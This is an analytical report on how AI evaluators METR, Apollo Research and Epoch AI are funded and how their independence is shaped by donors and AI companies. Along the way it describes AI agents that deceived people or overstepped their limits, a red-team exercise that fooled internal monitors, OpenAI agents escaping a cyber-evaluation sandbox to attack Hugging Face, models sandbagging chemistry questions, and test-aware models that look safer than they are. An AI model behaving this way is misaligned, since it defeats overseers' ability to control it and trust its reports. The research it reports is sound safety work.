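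According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still looking for money for its main projects. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Barnes has since said that METR is struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. The people it wants could also work for AI companies, which pay extremely well.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It used to be open to gifts from their employees, provided the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made by these employees or at their direction. This rule could matter a great deal now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly and many of its staff are rich. It could also affect Coefficient Giving, because METR would have to turn down a grant if Anthropic's co-founders had given Coefficient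 Giving the money and asked it to support METR.

METR does get free access to the companies' models, which it needs for its tests and also uses for its own research and engineering. A company could therefore make METR's work harder by restricting that access, even if it had never paid METR. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that she had sold all her shares in the company to avoid a conflict with METR's work. She had also signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when she left, though she later received legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable.

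### Whether Coefficient Giving funds METR

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that money from Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic went through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving to METR, and that METR then reviewed Anthropic's models favourably. Protos reported in its news article *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that his post had nearly 5 million views, but did not check whether the claim was true.

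Part of the claim is correct. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all of his Anthropic shares, and Forbes has estimated that he donated up to 0.8% of the company. Alexander Berger replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving itself. That is true, but it does little to answer the claim, because Coefficient Giving advises the foundation on where to give its money.

The evidence for the last link in Bass's chain is weak. METR does not name Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures among its donors, and the funder's entry for ARC lists only the two grants from 2022. The public record shows the funder supporting METR's parent organisation before the split, but not METR directly.

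This record has gaps. METR's list of donors ends with "many others", and METR keeps some information about its funding confidential, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Money from Coefficient Giving could also reach METR through one of the pooled funds on the list. But it would be strange for a list that includes individual supporters to leave out a donor on the scale Bass describes.

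### How the time horizon works

METR is best known for a chart of AI agents' time horizons. A time horizon measures an agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person, not by how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation.

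METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Each task includes all the information needed to do it, and a program can score the result. METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. An ordinary average would be 2.5 hours because it gives more weight to the slower person. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses estimates.

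The next step is elicitation, in which the researchers try the model on a small set of tasks to find an agent program that suits it. They then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger set and check whether the agent cheated. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, they fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It can be written as:

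*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* controls how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of each length, six times each.

| Time a person needs | Successes in 60 attempts | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 53 | 88% | 89% |
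| 30 minutes | 49 | 82% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 40 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 29 | 48% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 21 | 35% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |

The best-fitting curve has an *h* of about two hours and a *b* of about 1, so the agent's 50% time horizon is two hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this agent is 30 minutes.

The gap between the two can be much wider. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The shorter figure matters more to someone who needs dependable work.

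Even if a model has a two-hour horizon, its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The method suits Open Philanthropy's wish for a continuous scale unusually well, because the tasks take from very little time to many hours. Construct validity is more of a problem. METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, whereas most professionals already know their work well. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. An agent with a horizon of several hours might therefore be little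 help to an expert on a familiar project, as METR's developer trial suggested.

### Where the tasks run out

In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set of tasks and found faster progress. It had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, puts the newer trend at one doubling every three and a half months, or about tenfold a year. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so January's exact rate deserves some caution.

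By then METR was already starting to have too few long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon had run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR did not believe the upper end. A reader quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noticed that the model had solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16. Longer tasks are unlikely to be easier for the model, but with so few of them, a handful that happened to suit it could produce this result.

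METR added six more models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between February and April. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks that it fails about half the time. If the ten longest tasks take people 16 hours each and *b* is 1, the formula gives a horizon of 24 hours for an agent that solves six of them and 37 hours for one that solves seven. The real calculation uses all the tasks at once, but one result can still change the estimate a lot when an agent does well on the longest tasks.

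Longer tasks take a lot of labor to add, because people have to do them first. Three people each doing 20 forty-hour tasks would need 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Cheating also makes the results harder to trust. Business Standard describes a METR test in which an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly used hidden information to complete its tasks.

METR and Epoch AI have built a different kind of test, MirrorCode, in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents can already complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. This result shows that agents can do very long jobs when their progress is easy to check, but it is weaker evidence about jobs that depend on judgement.

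The chart now matters well beyond AI safety. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors study it closely and that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores. Cotra had expected good measurements to attract investment and speed up AI, and METR's chart may have done this more than any of the benchmarks her call paid for.

### The Frontier Risk Report

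Cotra joined METR in January 2026 and led a project that went beyond measuring capabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they were using internally. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without any person's knowledge or permission.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers the four weeks from 16 February. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the reasoning those models write out as they work. The companies also supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies which confidential details it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

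METR organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

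The evidence on opportunity came partly from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring systems with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, and current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for models to do the same.

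It concluded that agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected these findings to become less reassuring within months as models improved.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* had described METR's first tests with AI companies as informal pilots. But a company could still withdraw without the public finding out until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left after a bad result.

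METR has disclosed other compromises. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and challenged redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot. It said it made some of these choices because it depends on good relationships with the companies. Refusing their money does not remove this pressure, because METR needs their cooperation to do such work.

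### Break-ins during tests of hacking ability

Soon after METR warned about agents that overstep their limits, OpenAI's agents did so. In July 2026 they escaped from the isolated environment of a cyber evaluation, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face over several days. Hundreds eventually joined in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated how the agents had reasoned and worked together, and published their findings in August.

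The two investigators had different funders. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Coefficient Giving therefore helped make the investigation possible, but OpenAI could also use an evaluator that does not appear to depend on Coefficient Giving's money.

Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems in four incidents. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an article hostile to both Anthropic and METR, reports that in September the company gave METR eight weeks to investigate these incidents, with a possible extension. At the end of that month METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written evidence to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry.

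These incidents also raised questions about METR's own tests, which include hacking tasks. On 31 August METR (2026) said that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents attacking outsiders during its evaluations, and promised a fuller account. It disclosed that in March human attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive, but the risk is serious because METR holds confidential information from several competing companies. It restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers who need it, and they refer to the models by code names.

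### How far METR needed Open Philanthropy

METR's finances are good evidence that this work could be funded without Open Philanthropy. METR raised $71 million in six months, nearly three times what Open Philanthropy spent on its entire benchmark call. METR's time horizon measure also became far better known than any benchmark from that call.

In some ways, Open Philanthropy depended on METR more than METR depended on it. Cotra modeled the call for benchmark proposals on METR's early tests, and later joined METR.

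Open Philanthropy's money probably mattered most at the beginning. Its larger grant to ARC covered the year when Barnes's team was developing its methods, almost two years before the Audacious Project's money arrived. A million dollars can make a big difference to a small team that early, although ARC might have raised the money elsewhere.

Some of METR's later donors also came from the same circles. Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have long supported work on AI risk and might otherwise have funded another safety project, but most of the Audacious Project's money would probably have gone to causes such as health or education. By attracting it, METR brought new money into the field and left Open Philanthropy's budget for other grantees.

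The other grantees could not necessarily have done the same. METR had unusual access to AI companies and a chart that investors followed, yet it was still asking for money in late 2025. A university team with an unfinished benchmark would have had a much weaker case to make to the Gates Foundation or Jane Street's traders.

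## Apollo Research, and who should pay an evaluator

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether AI models deceive people or pursue hidden aims, asks AI companies to pay for its tests, whereas METR refuses to take any money from them. Apollo also accepted early grants from Open Philanthropy, and in January 2026 it became a for-profit company with outside investors.

### The early money

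Apollo launched in May 2023 with a team of eight. *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023) estimated a first-year funding gap of $1.4 million. Open Philanthropy filled it the following month with a grant of $1,535,480 (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). It gave another $2,178,700 in May 2024 (Good Ventures, *Apollo Research — General Support*), for a total of $3.7 million. The first grant came five months before the 2023 calls opened, and the second is not among the grants linked to the benchmark call.

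Apollo had 15 full-time staff by the time of the second grant. If each cost $200,000 a year, including computing and rent, the grant would have covered about nine months of expenses.

Apollo Research (2024) counted seven philanthropic funding sources and two commercial contracts in its first year. One source was Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. According to Manifund, Apollo withdrew $310,249 in 2023 and about $29,000 over the next year or so, from gifts of between $160 and $15,000. Manifund's *What we're funding* reports that one backer supported Apollo because they thought that people outside the big AI companies could do this research well without much computing power, and that a London office could hire talented people who would have trouble getting an American visa.

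The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors on grants, lists 2026 gifts to Apollo of $9,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $306,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. So Moskovitz's money has reached Apollo without going through Open Philanthropy. The fund lists only Tallinn as the source of METR's 2026 grant, which fits what METR says about its donors.

Apollo's leaders spent a lot of time raising this money. Apollo also lost job candidates to industry because it could not make firm offers quickly or match industry salaries. At the end of 2024 it had enough money for nine months and was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024).

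### Testing for hidden aims

Apollo mainly studies scheming, in which a model pretends to share people's goals while secretly pursuing others. It tests both whether a model can scheme and whether it does. Open Philanthropy's benchmark call had excluded tests of an agent's values, so Apollo was doing work that was ineligible for that funding.

For the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo had GPT-4 play a stock trader under pressure to make money. The model traded on an illegal tip and hid its reason for the trade from its manager. In 2024, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before release and found that o1 and several other models could scheme when given a goal that conflicted with what people wanted.

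This result changed what Apollo worked on. Apollo had described three arguments a developer could use to show that a model was safe: the model was unable to scheme, it could scheme but not do serious harm that way, or the developer's controls would stop it if it tried. Once several leading models had schemed in tests, Apollo thought the first argument no longer worked in general. It turned to testing whether models could sabotage AI research, and planned to test the controls next.

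In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of a method for reducing scheming, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one test, a model read that it would not be deployed if it did too well on chemistry questions, and it got some wrong on purpose.

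The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against covert action and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 settings that differed from those used in training.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

These improvements look dramatic, but the models sometimes realised they were in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of this awareness from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added them. So some of the improvement may come from models behaving well when they think they are being tested.

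The problem seems to be growing. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that an experimental model showed awareness of being tested 20.6% of the time, compared with 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experimental model had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It sometimes searched for the file containing the scoring program and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

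Awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = 10% × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

If the model recognises 2% of the tests, testers measure 9.8%. At 20.6% they measure 7.9%, and at 60%, 4%. The model's behaviour with ordinary users, when it doesn't suspect a test, is the same in all three cases. The share of tests a model recognises is also hard to measure, because it may recognise a test without writing this down.

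Apollo could not have done this study without OpenAI, which trained the models and let Apollo read their reasoning. A foundation can pay an evaluator's salaries but cannot give it this kind of access.

### From charity to company

At its launch, Apollo was a project of Rethink Priorities, a charity that handled its money and legal affairs. Apollo was considering becoming a for-profit but was wary of the incentives. It wrote that, ideally, philanthropists or governments would pay for everything.

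By November 2025, Apollo Research generally asked the organisations it worked for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It does not accept payment that depends on the result, or other grants or investments from an organisation it tests. It also removes staff from a test if they have a financial interest in the company concerned.

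Two months later, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose that its directors must consider alongside profit. Apollo Research (2026) said it changed because demand for its work was growing and a non-profit would struggle to meet it. The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round, which also included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not say how much it raised.

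Donors had paid for research at a non-profit, and the new company wanted to own some of it. Apollo hired an outside firm to value this intellectual property, and the company paid the non-profit the assessed price. The non-profit is to spend its remaining money on related work, such as building up the field of evaluation. This is a reasonable way to treat donors, but Apollo has not published the price, so outsiders can't judge whether it was fair.

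Apollo also reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the strongest supporters of Cotra's plan in 2023, took the first. The second will exist only once the board has grown from three members to six. Until then, the other two members can outvote him.

Apollo's main product is Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write code and can block what they are about to do. Apollo claims that Watcher handles trillions of tokens (pieces of text) a month for its customers. Apollo has also tried to defeat the monitoring systems that Anthropic and OpenAI made for their own coding agents. Those systems do much the same job as Watcher and could compete with it, so Apollo could gain from judging them harshly, whereas an evaluator's usual conflict of interest favors leniency.

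Evaluation has become a smaller part of Apollo Research's plans. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluation second to research on how scheming arises, because researchers cannot use tests of today's models to predict what the next generation will do. Apollo continues to test models with their developers, and its website carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of OpenAI's co-founders. The praise may be deserved, but an auditor that advertises its client's approval gives the client leverage, because the client can withdraw that approval.

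### What different kinds of money buy

A large foundation can help an evaluator start quickly and do research that no customer would buy. Open Philanthropy funded Apollo before Apollo had a track record in testing, and the money could go to unprofitable work such as studying how models represent ideas internally. Apollo could also publish unwelcome results without offending its funder, unless the foundation had interests of its own.

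The danger is dependence on one donor's judgement. Suppose an evaluator's income just covers its costs and it has nine months of spending in reserve. If it loses a donor that provides 20% of its income, the reserve covers the shortfall for 45 months. If the donor provides 80%, the reserve lasts about 11 months. An evaluator that relies so heavily on one donor has good reason to care what that donor thinks, whether the donor is a foundation or an AI company.

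AI companies can give evaluators early access to their models, which is more valuable than money. Outside testers sometimes get no access before release, sometimes less than a week and sometimes more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model and fix mistakes in those tests. Paying for a test also gives a company a reason to make the arrangements work, but a company that pays can still withhold access, and METR gets free access, which shows that companies will cooperate without paying.

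Apollo's ban on payment by result deals with the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that hopes for more work still has a reason to please the company. A company that dislikes an honest report can pay for it in full and hire someone else next time. If one contract is worth $500,000 and both sides expect four more like it, an evaluator that offends the company loses $2 million of future income without the company breaching any contract.

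Companies may also be able to see how evaluators work, since the tests often run on the companies' own systems. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator has too little privacy. For example, a company that can see the questions could train its model on them.

The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and argues that the work of Apollo, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute has ended up helping AI companies. This is partly right, because a company can mention an outside test in its system card even if the test was short and the result did not affect the release. But without outside testers, the public would have to rely on the companies' own claims and would know less about scheming than it does now.

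Apollo Research argues that outsiders also have a practical advantage, because detecting scheming requires expertise that developers don't need to build a product, and one evaluator can spread its cost across several companies. This is a reason to charge all of them, since an evaluator with five similar clients can afford to lose one. Apollo acknowledges that this arrangement works only if outside testing becomes normal.

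Companies could also pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first but announced in June 2025 that the institute was winding down. Pooling makes it harder for one company to punish an evaluator, but it gives less protection to an evaluator whose conclusions all the companies would dislike, especially if their own industry body controls the money.

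Governments have a stronger claim to act for the public, and they can test for dangers that involve classified information. The UK's institute hired Apollo to help build tests of deception, so public money can also support private evaluators. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends a mix of government work, contracts, grants and tests by the companies, with official accreditation to help maintain standards. Governments still have to find qualified people, and a new government can cut the budget or lose interest.

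Official backing can also make a test seem more conclusive than it is. UK AISI says the science is too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe, but it thinks such tests are useful for checking what companies claim and encouraging them to do better.

Many small donors would give an evaluator the most freedom, since none of them could do much harm by leaving. But Apollo would have needed 140 gifts of $10,000 to cover its first-year gap, and the gifts it later received on Manifund were mostly no bigger than that. Small donors also can't easily judge technical work or help an evaluator get access to a model. They are more useful for funding a new group's first few months than for paying for a test of a leading company's models.

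### The funder's ties to Anthropic

The case for foundation money is weaker if the foundation has a stake in a company that its grantees test. Critics raise this concern about Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021.

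The connection with the Amodei family is older than Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy explained a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief executive. A conflict of interest still exists after it is disclosed, although outsiders can then judge it.

Moskovitz's investment matters more now because of its size. If he donated 0.8% of Anthropic to his foundation, the top of Forbes' estimate, the stake was worth $12 billion at Anthropic's IPO valuation. That is more than the roughly $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given away since it began. A scandal that cut Anthropic's share price by 5% would cost the foundation $600 million, about 160 times Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo combined. The stake and the loss would be smaller if the foundation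 has sold shares or new investors have diluted its holding.

Berger replies, as in the dispute over METR, that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz has also given up the personal profit, so self-interest is an unlikely motive. But the staff who advise his foundation know that a higher share price would give them more to spend on causes they care about. People can find it easier to excuse a conflict of interest when the money will go to charity.

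There is no sign that the connection has softened Apollo's work. Apollo caught Anthropic's models, among others, scheming in 2024, and has since tested Anthropic's monitoring system for weaknesses. Open Philanthropy made both of its grants before Karnofsky joined Anthropic. Influence on the choice of grantees would be harder to detect, because there is no record of which evaluators a funder might have supported if it had no stake.

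Apollo's rules would take an employee with Anthropic shares off a test of Anthropic's models, but they don't cover donors who own shares in a company that Apollo tests. The foundation could reduce the conflict by selling its shares. Until it does, Coefficient Giving could disclose the stake whenever it recommends a grant to an evaluator of Anthropic, and ask someone with no stake to review the decision.

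### Gifts from AI company staff, and evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's stock market listing could soon create many more donors with the same conflict of interest. If its co-founders gave evaluators one-thousandth of the $112 billion they have promised to charity, or $112 million, that would be more than METR raised in its recent campaign. METR would refuse the money. Apollo's published rules forbid grants from the companies it tests but do not mention gifts from those companies' staff.

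A total ban protects an evaluator's reputation, but it turns away people who understand the risks well and may want their employer to face tougher tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has accepted gifts from AI company employees who are not executives. It works on standards for auditing AI companies and does not plan to do the audits itself, so it has less to gain from pleasing any one company. Gifts are easier to defend if the donors have sold their shares and have no say in which company the evaluator tests.

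In September 2026, Apollo Research published principles for embedded evaluations, in which outside testers work inside an AI company with about as much access as an employee. The testers would assess specific claims about safety and report their findings publicly. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument for earlier access, though Apollo would gain business if companies adopted its principles.

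Such work is expensive. Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) links to an account of a pilot at OpenAI in which six evaluators spent four months examining training, testing and the company's internal use of its models. Assuming each evaluator cost $25,000 a month, the pilot would have cost $600,000. At that rate, permanent teams of six at three companies would cost $5.4 million a year, well above Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo combined. A foundation of Coefficient Giving's size could afford this, but small donors almost certainly could not. If the companies pay instead, the evaluators will depend on them for income as well as office space, and the contracts will need to specify who can dismiss the evaluators and who decides what they publish.

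## Epoch AI: measuring progress while working with the companies measured

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks how fast AI is advancing, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and also does paid work for AI companies. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it tests and compares. Its *Our funding* lists donors and clients but not how much the clients paid.

### What the funder gave

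Epoch started in April 2022. Rethink Priorities, the charity that later hosted Apollo, handled its administration. In its report for that year, Epoch said it had 13 staff, some part-time, and the only funding it named was $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later made eight more grants to Epoch.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
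| February 2023 | $188,558 | Investigations of big questions about AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
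| Total | $47,845,707 | |

The October 2026 grant is almost exactly a third of the $68 million renewal that Coefficient Giving announced the month before, so it may be the first of three payments. Epoch spent only $5 million in 2025.

Open Philanthropy has supplied about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Its share of Epoch's total income is less clear. Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025, according to its annual report (Epoch AI (2026)), and the two Open Philanthropy grants from that year equal 83% of that. But Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the $4.1 million grant to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does. Including it would put the funder's share of 2025 income above 100%, so Epoch must have counted at least some of the money in other years.

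At the start of 2026, Epoch's four directors included Ajeya Cotra, who had led Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls for proposals. That January she joined METR, which was paying Epoch to build a benchmark of long software projects.

### Counting chips and computing power

Much of Epoch's work is collecting data. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips and chip sales, and uses satellite images and building permits to follow the construction of large data centres. Outsiders can see a new data centre long before anyone trains a model in it, so the construction data can give early warning of how fast AI might advance.

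One of the main quantities is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Companies often keep this secret, but researchers can estimate it from the hardware. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chips were busy only 30% of the time, the estimate would be a third too high.

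Epoch also publishes forecasts based on such data. *AI in 2030* extends the trends in computing power, electricity and training data to the end of the decade, and concludes that developers could probably overcome each obstacle to further growth. Google DeepMind commissioned the report and has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Epoch says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting such work, and readers can check much of the reasoning against public data.

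### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmarks saturate so quickly that researchers often can't compare an old model with a new one on the same test. In October 2025 Epoch introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index to make old and new models comparable. The index is based on a method that Epoch developed with Google DeepMind researchers, and works like the statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who took different exams.

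The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the model's score will be:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. In this example, *a* is 1 for both benchmarks and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

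| Model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 50% | 4 |

Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts its capability 2 points higher. B scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 points above B's capability, at 4. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 4. A and C were not tested on the same benchmark, but B's results on both make it possible to compare them. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark and A would score 2% on the hard one.

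The real index uses at least four scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks, and its scale has larger numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

A single scale works best if models that are better at one thing are also better at everything else. They mostly are, but Epoch's separate indices show some exceptions. Astra scores 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The overall ranking would mislead an employer choosing a programming agent. The index also has the same faults as the benchmarks behind it, so if developers train their models to do well on popular tests, it will rise faster than the models' usefulness.

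### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

Epoch's best-known benchmark is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A model taking the test can run code while it works, and it submits its answer, often a whole number or a formula, as a short program that can be marked automatically. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. Nobody marks the proof, so a model can sometimes score by finding a shortcut.

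The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of the benchmark. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owned the problems and could see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the problems and solutions. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

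Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but got it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. Leading models had scored less than 2% on the benchmark, and OpenAI reported just over 25% for o3, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support that day but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

According to a contractor's January 2025 complaint, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems and signed agreements to keep them confidential, and most still thought only Epoch would use their work. Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's access, AI News reported.

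Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open. He at first blamed the contract, but in a fuller account Epoch said the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch had told only some of them.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. But OpenAI could still benefit by testing one experimental model after another and keeping whichever changes raised the score, while its rivals had to ask Epoch to run each test. Outsiders also had no independent check on o3's result. OpenAI had run the test itself, and according to *bruce's Shortform*, Epoch's lead mathematician said on 19 January that the held-back set did not exist yet.

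Epoch now promises to tell contributors about company funding and access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It followed these rules when it wrote Tier 4, an extra set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch withheld the questions and solutions for 20 of them from OpenAI. It also discloses that it invests part of its own money in AI and chip companies, so that it will have more to spend if AI grows quickly, which is when it expects its work to matter most. The investment is another conflict of interest, though probably a small one.

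Open Philanthropy made its only grant specifically for FrontierMath two months after the apology. The $70,000 was partly for a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt some of the problems, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*. FrontierMath would have fit poorly with Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call, which excluded ordinary question-and-answer tests. But Open Philanthropy's general support had kept Epoch running while it built FrontierMath, which one AI company would own.

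### Did access raise OpenAI's scores?

The held-back problems allow a rough check of whether OpenAI's models had learned the solutions that OpenAI had. If they had, they should do worse on the problems whose solutions Epoch kept to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch held them back |
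|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

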